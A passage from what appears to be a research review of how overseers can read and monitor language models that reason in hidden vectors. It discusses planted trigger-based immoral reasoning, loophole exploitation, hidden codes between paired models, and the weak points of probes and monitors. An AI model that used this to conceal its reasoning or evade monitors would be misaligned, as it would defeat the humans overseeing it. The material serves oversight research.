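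Making a small change to an early thought, in the direction that made the correct answer more likely, changed 24.1 percent of answers, more than twice as many as removing the thoughts altogether. This shows that the vectors can steer the model, but not that they normally do, because the edit adds information about the right answer. Edits of the same size in random directions would be a fairer comparison than removal. Chang and colleagues also improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points with several kinds of edit.

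In another test, the researchers transplanted all the latent thoughts from one problem into another. This changed 2.5 percent of answers, compared with 95.0 percent when they transplanted a written chain. They interpret the latent result as a transfer of reasoning plans, because latent thoughts scored 48.3 percent on a measure of movement towards the other problem's answer, and written chains scored 30.0 percent. But transplanting a latent sequence should have changed far more answers if it contained most of the plan, so the models evidently relied mainly on the question.

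Aswal and colleagues measured accuracy with and without the thoughts.

| Model | Logic puzzles: with / without (%) | Arithmetic: with / without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed-up stages | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 |

On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without the thoughts, while the model with mixed-up stages improved. That model's latent thoughts affected its answers, but on balance made them worse. Removing pause tokens also lowered accuracy, even though they contain no problem-specific content when they enter the network. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from losing extra computation or from an unfamiliar format. Lowe and colleagues similarly warned that cutting off a channel between agents after training can make a network fail even if its messages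 were empty.

*CALR* (2026) separates these explanations for models whose latent thoughts are based on images of written reasoning. It replaced latent thoughts with ones from other problems or, in other runs, randomised or deleted them. In a model with continuous latent thoughts, the answers depended on the presence of vectors of the right kind, but hardly at all on which problem they came from. A deletion test alone would have made it seem that these interchangeable vectors carried reasoning.

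To test content more directly, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem, then on a partner problem with a different answer. During the second run, they put back vectors from the first and measured how far the original output returned:

$$IE = 1 - \frac{KL_{\text{restored}}}{KL_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Each KL term is the distance between a run's output probabilities and those of the original run. A value of 1 means the vectors fully restored the original output, and 0 means they restored none of it. In logic puzzles, latent thoughts restored none of the original output, while vectors from the prompt restored much of it. In arithmetic, restoring a single thought had a small effect, but restoring all of them together brought back much of the original output in both Coconut and CODI. Those thoughts must have contained something specific to the first problem.

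The researchers also found the directions in each thought that the model's error was most sensitive to. Erasing those directions lowered arithmetic accuracy, while erasing the same number of random directions did not. In logic puzzles, erasing them did no harm, but greatly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random ones did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models can use latent thoughts to a greater or lesser degree. However, they amplified the directions by a factor of up to 100, so the changed answers may only show how a network responds to vectors it would never produce.

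### Which claims survive

Models use their latent thoughts for arithmetic, at least when the models are small. Experiments that remove the thoughts, restore them or erase selected directions all support this. The models don't use them for logic puzzles, which they solve about as well without them. In Chang and colleagues' larger models, latent thoughts affect some answers, but removing or transplanting them seldom changes the answer, which suggests that the answer depends mostly on the question. Larger models may be able to solve many of these problems without intermediate steps, which would explain the difference from GPT-2. Running both studies' interventions on the same models, from small to large, would test this explanation.

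The claim that people can recover reasoning steps from latent thoughts also holds up for arithmetic, but it is less informative than it seemed, because the same steps can be recovered from models without latent thoughts. Such a pattern alone is not enough evidence that a model is searching or calculating in a particular way.

We don't yet know whether the vectors stand for the recovered steps, because neither study changed one intermediate result and checked for the matching change in the answer. In Carmen's problem, the crosswords take 30 minutes and the sudokus 40, for a total of 70. If the vector does stand for these steps, and an overseer could replace only the part that a probe decodes as 30 with the corresponding part for 50, the model should answer 90. If the answer changed to some other number, the vector would matter, but the overseer would have misread it. If the answer stayed at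 70, the probe would have found a number that the model doesn't use, much as Lowe and colleagues' onlooker could read messages that made no difference to the receiver.

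## Translating vectors into human language

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. If an overseer trains one to detect the number 30, it won't reveal that the same vector also encodes a plan to deceive the user. A translator would turn the whole vector into a sentence, so the overseer wouldn't have to guess its contents first. The hard part is deciding when a vector and a sentence mean the same thing, because nobody can read both.

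### Matching beliefs

Translation software usually learns from sentences paired with their translations, but Andreas and colleagues (2017) had no such pairs for the vectors that their agents exchanged. They could have paired the messages that a person and an agent send in the same situation, but those messages might convey different information. Their method, belief matching, instead translates a vector into the sentence that gives a listener the most similar belief about the speaker's situation.

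Suppose that a listener in situation $x_b$ receives a message $z$. The listener's belief is a probability for each situation $x_a$ that the speaker might be in, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z,x_b) = p(x_a \mid z,x_b) = \frac{p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z\mid x_a')\,p(x_a',x_b)}.$$

Here $p(z\mid x_a)$ is how often a speaker in situation $x_a$ sends $z$, and $p(x_a,x_b)$ is how often the two situations occur together.

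In this invented example, another car is equally likely to be approaching a crossing, on it or past it.

| Message | How often the speaker sends it when approaching / on it / past it (%) | Listener's belief (%) | Divergence from the vector's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector | 0 / 80 / 20 | 0 / 80 / 20 | 0 |
| "In the middle" | 0 / 60 / 20 | 0 / 75 / 25 | 0.01 |
| "I'm through" | 0 / 10 / 90 | 0 / 10 / 90 | 1.36 |

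The last column gives the KL divergence in natural units. "In the middle" is the better translation, even though people use it less often than the agent uses the vector. The full score averages the divergence over the situations in which the two messages are likely to occur:

$$q(z,z') = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z,X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',X_b)\big)\,\big|\,z,z'\big].$$

To translate a vector $z$, the method computes $q$ for every phrase $z'$ in a list and picks the phrase with the lowest score.

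Summing over every possible situation would take too long, so the researchers drew random samples. One network estimated how likely the agent was to send a given vector in each situation, and another did the same for people's phrases. Noise in the agents' channel helped by spreading each message over nearby vectors, which made these probabilities smoother.

### When a false belief leads to the right action

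Andreas and colleagues rejected the alternative of matching what listeners do because of an example with three shapes: a large shape with few sides, a large hexagon and a small shape with many sides. The speaker's language has a name for each shape. The listener's language has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull one lever if the speaker's shape is large and another if it is small.

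Suppose the speaker says "hexagon". Belief matching translates this as "many", which is true but leaves the listener unsure which of two shapes it is and therefore which lever to pull. A translator designed only to get the right lever pulled would choose "few". The only shape with few sides is large, so the listener would pull the right lever while believing something false about the shape.

An overseer needs the first kind of translation. The example also shows why task success is not enough to test a translator. If two agents still succeed at their task after a translator replaces their messages, the translations preserve what the listener needs for the task, but they may mislead a person who reads them.

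### What a small divergence guarantees

Since belief matching ignores the listener's actions, a close match might still lead to bad decisions. Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that the listener always takes the action that is best given its belief. If the translation's score $q$ is at most $D$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{translated}}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{original}}] - \sqrt{2D}.$$

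The proof starts from the total variation distance $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two beliefs. The expected reward of a fixed action differs by at most $\delta$ between the two beliefs. The proof applies this bound twice, once when switching from the original belief to the translated one and once when switching back, so the total loss is at most $2\delta$. Pinsker's inequality shows that $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so the loss is at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

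The guarantee is useful only for very close matches. With $D = 0.02$, roughly the divergence between a 50–50 belief and a 60–40 one, the listener can lose up to 0.2, a fifth of the reward range. With $D = 0.5$, the possible loss is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Translating "hexagon" as "many" has a divergence of 0.69, above 0.5, and the listener may pull the wrong lever.

A second result shows that belief matching can work even when people play the game in different ways. For example, most drivers might describe their position relative to the crossing, while a few give coordinates. If the agents' vectors encode coordinates, ordinary translation methods would tend to pick a relative description, because people use those most often in the same situations. Belief matching can find the rarer phrase that matches the vector. The proof assumes that the two groups' messages don't overlap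 and that one group's messages match the vectors exactly.

### Colours, birds and cars

The researchers first tried the method on games in which a speaker identified one of two colours or one of two pictures of birds. Belief matching worked better than both random translation and a "direct" method that chose the phrase people were most likely to use in the same situations. In the colour game, listeners did slightly better with translated vectors than with people's own colour words, so the agents had apparently found a more effective way to describe colours, which still worked after translation.

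The driving game was harder. The researchers recorded nearly 400 games between pairs of people, who sent more than 2,000 messages. To test a translation, they gave a listener the translated message and asked which of two situations the speaker had been in. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Speaker and listener | Random translation (%) | Direct method (%) | Belief matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
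| Machine messages put into English | 50 | 45 | 57 |
| English messages put into the machine code | 50 | 45 | 61 |

Without translation, listeners were right 85 percent of the time when both sides used the machine code and 77 percent when both used English. Belief matching therefore recovered some of the meaning but lost most of it. The English-language listener was a model of a person, and it agreed with real people 77 percent of the time in this game.

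The researchers also measured whether the cars reached their destinations. They replayed a person's moves and messages from a recorded game and translated the messages for an agent driving the other car. The completion rate was 67 percent with both belief matching and the direct method, and 64 percent with random translations. It would therefore be hard to tell a good translator from a random one by completion rate alone.

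Belief matching needs a set of known situations and people who have played the same game. Arithmetic problems nearly meet both requirements, because written solutions show what people write at each stage. But latent reasoning poses a problem that the driving game did not, because everything in a latent thought follows from the prompt and the model's weights. A perfect Bayesian listener that knew both would learn nothing from the thoughts, so any phrase consistent with the prompt would match them equally well.

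This difficulty is an inference from the definition of $q$, and Andreas and colleagues do not discuss it. A researcher could avoid the difficulty by hiding the question from the listener, as self-explainable latent reasoning does when the model writes out its latent thoughts.

### Translation without a shared game

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, removed the need for human players. They trained agents to identify one photograph among ten using messages of six symbols, each from a set of 64. They then gave a translation system the agents' messages and a separate collection of English captions, without telling it which message went with which caption. They call this the first attempt to translate such codes without parallel data. They count Andreas and colleagues' recordings as parallel data, although those contained no matched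 pairs.

The system starts as a language model trained on English and then learns to process the agents' messages. In the next stage, called back-translation, it translates a message into English and learns to recover the original from the translation. It does the same in the other direction, starting with captions. It also learns to restore damaged sentences, which keeps its output fluent.

The researchers varied how similar the nine wrong pictures were to the target. BLEU here compares each translation with human captions.

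| Wrong pictures if the target is a giraffe | Agents' success (%) | BLEU of translations |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of nine other categories | 78.4 | 9.21 |
| Other giraffes | 70.5 | 7.41 |
| Any pictures | 80.2 | 6.85 |
| Other animals, such as cows | 77.4 | 6.08 |

Translations of messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the trained agents' messages contained information the system could use. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, though it had far fewer captions to learn from. Codes were easiest to translate when the wrong pictures came from other categories. Levy and colleagues suggest this is because those games encourage agents to communicate about kinds of things, as captions do.

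Success at the game did not predict how well a code would translate. The agents that had to tell giraffes apart did worst at their game, but their code was the second easiest to translate. The researchers suspect that these agents relied on simple features such as the camera angle or the background, and that their small, predictable set of symbols helped the translator. If so, some of the translations may be misleading, because a translator trained on captions will tend to write that a giraffe is standing in a field even if the message was about the camera angle.

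A second measure, which compares text with the picture directly, supports this caution. The best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions. The translations usually captured the main subject, but some added things that weren't there, such as a computer mouse. Shuffling one trained agent's messages among the pictures and scoring the translations again would show how much of the overlap with the captions comes from the messages. Any overlap that remained would come from the system's knowledge of what captions usually contain.

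Each code also needed its own translator. When the researchers repeated the game from different random starting points, the pictures that were easy to translate differed from run to run. A developer who retrains a latent reasoning model may likewise be unable to reuse the old translator, at least if nothing in the training ties the vectors to words.

### How many latent thoughts a model needs

Work on latent reasoning models began with a simpler kind of translation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for single words and numbers in the latent thoughts of Coconut and CODI. They tested versions of both based on GPT-2 and on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Each model produced six latent thoughts per problem.

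Before translating the latent thoughts, they checked whether the models' answers depended on them. In an early-stopping test, they inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts and compared the resulting answer with the usual one. On the logic puzzles, latent thoughts made almost no difference, whereas models that reasoned in writing needed 47 to 98 percent of their chains. On arithmetic, all the models needed at least some of their latent thoughts.

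Even on arithmetic, latent thoughts helped little when training was equal. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each of four models to answer immediately, after latent thoughts and after written reasoning. Latent thoughts beat an immediate answer by 5.9 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in another, and were slightly worse in the other two. Written reasoning beat latent thoughts in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. The arithmetic results below come from the models trained only for latent reasoning.

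### Finding the solution in the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection is a way to interpret a vector by listing the tokens whose output weights match it best. Dilgren and Wiegreffe scored every token against each latent thought, as a model does when it chooses its next token, and kept the ten with the highest scores.

In one example, Coconut's latent thoughts on a problem about Carmen's puzzles are translated into ranked lists of words and numbers. The problem's written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The first thought's list included 3 and 10, and the second had 30 at the top. The fourth included 5 and 8, and the fifth had 40 at the top. In the list for the position right after the last thought, 70 was at the top. The lists also contained irrelevant entries, such as "whereas" and −20.

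To do this for more than a thousand problems, the researchers wrote a search that works backwards from the final answer. It checks whether the numbers needed for the last step appear in the lists of earlier thoughts, then looks for the numbers that produced those, and so on. If it finds every step of a correct solution in the right order, it counts the solution as present. The search ignores operators such as + and × because they rarely appeared in the lists.

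When a model answered correctly, the search found at least one full solution 93 percent of the time for Coconut with GPT-2 and 65 to 71 percent of the time for the other three models. For these figures, the search could take numbers from the question. When it could not, the rate fell to 65 percent for Coconut with GPT-2 and to between 8 and 17 percent for the other three, because those three models generally stored the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them. When a model answered incorrectly, the search found a correct solution 24 to 36 percent of the time.

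With ten tokens per thought, the search might find a solution by luck. To test this, the researchers also searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Taking the best of five attempts, they found one only 2 to 8 percent of the time.

This baseline rules out the simplest kind of luck, but it is lenient. A solution to another problem usually uses numbers that aren't in this question. The correct solution to Carmen's problem uses 10, 3, 5 and 8, which are all in the question, so only 30 and 40 have to appear in the latent thoughts. A single-step problem passes automatically if the answer is right. Wrong calculations with the question's own numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80, would make a harder baseline. The evidence would be stronger if those turned up much less often than the correct steps.

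### Finding a solution without an answer key

An overseer usually has no correct solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, proposes steps and then checks them with changed prompts. It works like this:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in each latent thought as the result of a step.
2. List the calculations that could have produced it from earlier results, numbers in the previous thought or numbers in the question.
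3. Change one of the numbers in the question and see whether the result in the latent thought changes as predicted.
4. Connect the steps that pass into a chain that leads to the answer.

Suppose the second thought shows 30 and the proposed step is 10 × 3. If that step is right, changing Carmen's time per crossword from 10 minutes to 12 should make the thought show 36. If the real step was something else, such as 5 × 6, the thought should still show 30. The researchers tried three changes for each step.

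For Coconut with GPT-2, forward chaining found a complete chain for 93 percent of correct answers when at least one of the three checks had to succeed, 84 percent when at least two did and 67 percent when all three did. Its success rate was far lower for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points. The rate was also up to 49 points lower for the larger Coconut model than for the smaller one, while CODI's results changed little with model size.

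Changing the prompt provides better evidence than searching for known numbers, because a number that is in the list by chance is unlikely to change in the predicted way. It still doesn't show that the model uses the number, because the new prompt affects both the latent thought and the answer, and the two could change together without one causing the other. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this limit and mention a 2025 experiment in which Cywiński and colleagues altered CODI's vectors directly and confirmed that the model needs its intermediate results.

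The method worked on only 460 of the test problems, where every number was different and fitted into a single token. It depends on each thought serving the same function when the numbers change. In longer calculations, the thoughts may not contain all the intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a 2026 study by Liang and Pan in which CODI's latent thoughts contained the intermediate results of short chains but not the middle results of chains with three or more steps.

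Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main caution is that models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining may be much harder to read this way. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their latent thoughts contain those solutions. The caution agrees with the studies of language drift, in which agents kept to human usage only while something in their training required it.

Vocabulary projection can also miss content that isn't a word the model is about to write. Engels and colleagues examined DiffusionGemma's vectors on 800 user prompts and found that most of the words with a substantial probability were guesses at the final word in the same place or nearby. This is reassuring for DiffusionGemma, whose vectors are blends of word vectors by design. But an intention like "make the code look secure without fixing it" takes a sentence to express, and a list of likely words would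 convey it poorly.

### Asking questions about a vector

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's vectors as input and answers questions about them in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind was questions about hidden instructions, such as what tone the model had been told to use. The second was yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, the oracle received vectors from a passage and had to give the words before or after it. Examples of this third kind require no human labels.

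The oracle's prompt contains placeholders, one for each vector. At an early layer, the researchers add each vector $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The hardest tests involved information that was not in the text. In one, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. In another, models had learned facts about invented people, and the oracle saw only the vectors from a sentence giving a person's name. When asked for a fact such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14 percent of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time. The oracles had never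 trained on vectors from these altered models.

The test with names guards against text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text behind a vector and answers from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. An oracle reading latent thoughts could even solve Carmen's problem itself, as a very powerful probe could. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's projection cannot do this because it only multiplies the vector by a matrix.

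Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracles often give wrong answers and respond even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express doubt. Leading questions such as "Is the model planning to deceive the user?" make this worse because they suggest an answer. Simply rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 percent in similar oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained.

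### An autoencoder with text in the middle

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder needs no question. It is the pair of models that turns an activation into text and back. The verbalizer writes a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens for a vector $h$, and training reduces the squared error of the other model, the reconstructor:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

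where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average vector and 1 if it rebuilds every vector exactly. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Text can thus capture most of the variation between vectors, but it misses 20 to 40 percent, and squared error weights all variation equally, whether or not it affects the model. Andreas and colleagues' theorem limits how much a listener can lose when two beliefs are close, but two vectors being close implies no such limit, because a small difference between them can greatly affect the model that reads them.

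The best evidence for the explanations comes from editing them and seeing whether the model's output changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme for "grab it", the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words throughout the explanation, then converted both versions back into vectors. They added the difference between these vectors to the model's own vector. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it, such as "house".

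Explanations have also led researchers to facts they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The other language kept appearing in the explanations long before the model switched to it, as though the user were really a native speaker of it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

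Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which an AI auditor tried to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools.

Many details in the explanations are false. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a source the text never mentions. The general theme is right more often than the specifics, and claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. An overseer can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about what the model intends that way.

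### Whether the explanations could drift

The autoencoder is also a communication game with no reward for text that people can understand, so its text could drift away from English as the agents' did.

In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs, the text degenerated into garble while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, they now first have Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of short texts. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the vector at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vector from the summary. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the vectors. During the reward training that follows, a KL penalty discourages unusual text.

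They also tested the explanations for hidden codes. If the verbalizer hid information in its word choice or the order of its points, rewriting the text should make reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made it only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow during training. But writing quality declined steadily, which is a mild form of structural drift. The researchers think the pair would probably develop a hidden code with enough training.

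Their tests would miss one kind of private convention. In the game with the cartoon children, the trained receiver inferred something from "Mike has a hat" that people did not. Similarly, if a verbalizer mentioned a king whenever a text had a certain formal tone, the reconstructor could learn to treat "king" as a sign of that tone. A paraphrase or French translation of the verbalizer's description would still mention a king, so the reconstruction would be almost as accurate.

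In the paper, deleting true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, as we would expect if the words mostly have their ordinary meanings. But deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, so some false claims carry information. The harmless explanation is that a false claim can still narrow down the subject, as when the name of the wrong king identifies the right dynasty.

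Researchers could separate these explanations by training two autoencoders independently on the same model and swapping their reconstructors. A reconstructor from the other pair could use the ordinary association between kings and dynasties, but not a private convention in which "king" stands for a formal tone. If the swap made reconstruction much less accurate, and this effect grew with training, the pairs would be developing private conventions. The test borrows from the experiments in which agents that could communicate with each other failed with unfamiliar partners.

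### From ordinary vectors to latent thoughts

Researchers have mostly used activation oracles and natural language autoencoders on vectors from models that reason in words. Latent thoughts may be harder to translate, because the first stage of the autoencoder's training needs a text to summarise for each vector, and a latent thought has no text of its own. Developers could use the written step that the thought replaced, but a model that learned to reason in vectors through rewards alone would have no such step.

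The autoencoder also depends on the model's existing ability to put its own vectors into words, since both halves begin as copies of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information cannot be verbalized. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour, for example, might be detectable in the vectors even though the model has no words for it. If training moved a latent reasoning model's concepts away from human ones, an overseer would need translation more, but the model's copies would be worse at it.

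Computing time is another obstacle. Writing hundreds of tokens to explain each vector makes it impractical to read every position in a long transcript. Latent reasoning models use few vectors at present, so an overseer could translate all of them. The versions of Coconut and CODI that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied use six per problem. But if developers adopted latent reasoning to save computing time, a full written explanation of every vector could take more computing time than the written reasoning the vectors replaced.

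In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey reports Anthropic's assessment that turning a model's internal activity into text has proved more feasible than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this approach, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. It sees them as more urgent now because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought.

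## How well monitoring works on models that reason in vectors

To stop misconduct, a monitor only has to flag the runs that contain it and leave most of the others alone. The monitor can be a person, a language model that reads text, or a probe that reads internal vectors. An overseer doesn't have to understand everything in a latent thought, so monitoring might work even if nobody can translate the vectors. It might also fail when the reasoning is in readable text.

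### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 runs. A monitor that never flags anything has an accuracy of 90 percent, although it is useless. Another monitor that catches 8 of the 10 bad runs and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 good ones has an accuracy of 89 percent.

OpenAI's researchers use a score that avoids this problem. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good runs that it leaves alone. The score is the square of their geometric mean, which is simply their product:

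$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

The silent monitor scores 0 × 1 = 0, and the other one scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags runs at random scores at most 0.25.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, warns that accuracy and F1 score are unreliable for comparing the monitorability of models because both depend on how often a model misbehaves. If the model in the example misbehaved in 50 runs instead of 10 and the monitor kept the same two rates, its F1 score would rise from 0.59 to 0.84, while g-mean² would stay at 0.72. The paper also points out that monitorability depends on the monitor's skill as well as on how informative the model's output is, so a low score can result from a weak monitor.

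OpenAI uses three kinds of tests. Some change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model. Others use problems that can only be solved in certain ways, such as with a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor finds evidence of one of them. The third kind uses tasks whose results can reveal that the model cheated. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the task's tests anyway, the model must have cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the code for computing the score with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

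Many monitors give each run a number instead of a yes or no. Researchers often rate these monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher number than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

### Written and latent reasoning compared

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) used this measure to compare monitors on four versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. One version answered directly and one reasoned in writing. The other two reasoned in latent thoughts, one using CODI and the other using SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder that learns to reconstruct one written step from each latent thought.

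The monitors had to detect whether a model relied on a hint. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, for example, the user might mention they think the answer is 70. A model relies on the hint if it answers 70 with the hint and something else without it. The monitors had only the run with the hint.

Ferreira and colleagues used correct hints, so an answer that matched the hint could mean either that the model used the hint or that it solved the problem itself. If the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have detected their use just by comparing the answer with the hint, because these models seldom reach a particular wrong answer on their own.

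The published CODI and SIM-CoT models did not exploit hints in arithmetic. A correct hint lowered their accuracy from about 56 percent to about 30 percent. The researchers therefore trained all four versions to use hints and saved copies during training, which relied on hints to different degrees. A crude monitor that flagged every answer matching the hint fell further behind the trained monitors as reliance on hints increased.

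The table gives average AUROC over these copies, first on the kind of problem the monitors were trained on and then on a new dataset. Ferreira and colleagues report the second figure and the change between the two, so the first is calculated from those.

| Task and monitor | Direct answer | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: visible text | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
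| Arithmetic: vocabulary projection | – | – | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.79 |
| Arithmetic: probe on the answer | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Everyday questions: visible text | 0.71 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| Everyday questions: vocabulary projection | – | – | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| Everyday questions: probe on the answer | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.53 |

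Written reasoning has a clear advantage only when the monitor reads the visible text of an arithmetic problem, because a model that uses a hint often contradicts its own reasoning there. Its answer disagreed with its last calculation in 79 percent of the cases where it relied on the hint and in 4 percent of the others. On everyday questions, a model can write plausible support for almost any answer, and the written chain gave the monitor little help. Replacing the chains in the hint-reliant cases with unrelated ones, which forced a mismatch, raised the monitor's score on these questions from 0.68 to 0.82.

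Vocabulary projection, which lists the words that best match each latent thought, recovered most of the loss in arithmetic. SIM-CoT's decoder did not, even though it is meant to put latent thoughts into words. On everyday questions, the decoder's output for every latent thought began with the same uninformative word, "People".

A probe on the model's vectors at the answer was the most reliable monitor overall. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in words. This favors developers, who have that access. Someone who sees only a model's text can monitor it less well when it reasons in vectors, at least in arithmetic.

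The monitors may have scored well partly by recognising problems that were too hard for the model, rather than by detecting its use of hints. Every hint was correct, so a model relied on it only when it would otherwise have got the problem wrong. The visible-text scores fit this explanation, because a monitor reached 0.87 on the model that answered directly and showed no reasoning. To check, researchers could train a predictor on the problems without hints and have it guess which ones the model would fail. If it also scored about 0.9, the monitors would have shown little ability to detect how the model reached its answer.

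The drop on new everyday questions is another reason for caution. The probe for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, close to guessing. An overseer who had tested it only on familiar questions would have trusted it far too much.

### Detecting planted misconduct

Relying on a hint is mild misconduct, so Ramjee tested whether probes can also detect harmful intentions, using a small Coconut model based on GPT-2. The model was trained on 10,000 everyday social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Two markers in the prompt determined which line it learned. One "armed" the model with immoral reasoning, and the other let that reasoning affect the answer.

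| Markers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training examples | Moral answers in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2 |
| Arming marker | Immoral | 91.7 |
| Release marker | Moral | 93.8 |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4 |

The armed model's answers look almost the same as the normal model's. Ramjee trained a linear probe on each latent thought to tell prompts with both markers from prompts with only the release marker, then tested whether it could tell prompts with only the arming marker from prompts with neither. The probe was right 89.4 percent of the time at the first latent thought and 58.3 percent at the sixth, where guessing would give 50. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning harm early and then suppressing it, and recommends monitoring early latent thoughts.

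A simpler explanation is that the probe may have detected only a trace of the arming marker. In both training and testing, the prompts it had to flag contained the marker and the others did not. Such a trace could also fade as the latent thoughts approached the answer, producing the same decline. Training a model with several arming markers would help to settle this. If a probe trained on one marker also worked on the others, it would be detecting something they had in common, such as the immoral reasoning.

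Even if the probe detects immoral reasoning, planted cases are probably easier to catch than ones that arise in training. Immoral reasoning appeared in 40 percent of the training examples for Ramjee's model, always after the same marker and in contrast to a moral alternative. Nothing pushes a model that learns misconduct through rewards to keep it so separate. When Anwar and colleagues trained models on tasks with loopholes, some wrote correct steps and exploited the loophole only at the end. If a model reasoned this way in vectors, its reasoning could be almost identical to honest reasoning. Ramjee also says it is an open question whether the pattern would appear without planted triggers.

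Real misconduct may also be rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs contain it and that a probe misclassifies 10.6 percent of both good and bad runs. The probe would catch about 9 of the bad runs and wrongly flag about 1,060 good ones. An overseer could use it to select runs for closer inspection, but not to block them automatically.

A better test would be to train latent reasoning models on tasks with loopholes and check whether a probe built from planted cases catches the models that learn to exploit the loopholes. Planted cases are still useful for ruling out a method, since a monitor that misses them is unlikely to catch subtler ones.

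### A model between text and vectors

Engels and colleagues also compared the monitorability of DiffusionGemma, which revises whole blocks of text using both words and vectors, with that of Gemma 4, the ordinary language model it is based on. They gave a monitor each model's written reasoning and answer, and the two models had similar g-mean² scores, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually give a monitor less information.

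The result is encouraging but doesn't cover deliberate misconduct. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one available test whose outcome would have revealed misbehaviour, so the test couldn't show whether the monitor would catch it. The model also writes long answers block by block, as an ordinary model writes token by token, which may be why so much of its reasoning remains visible.

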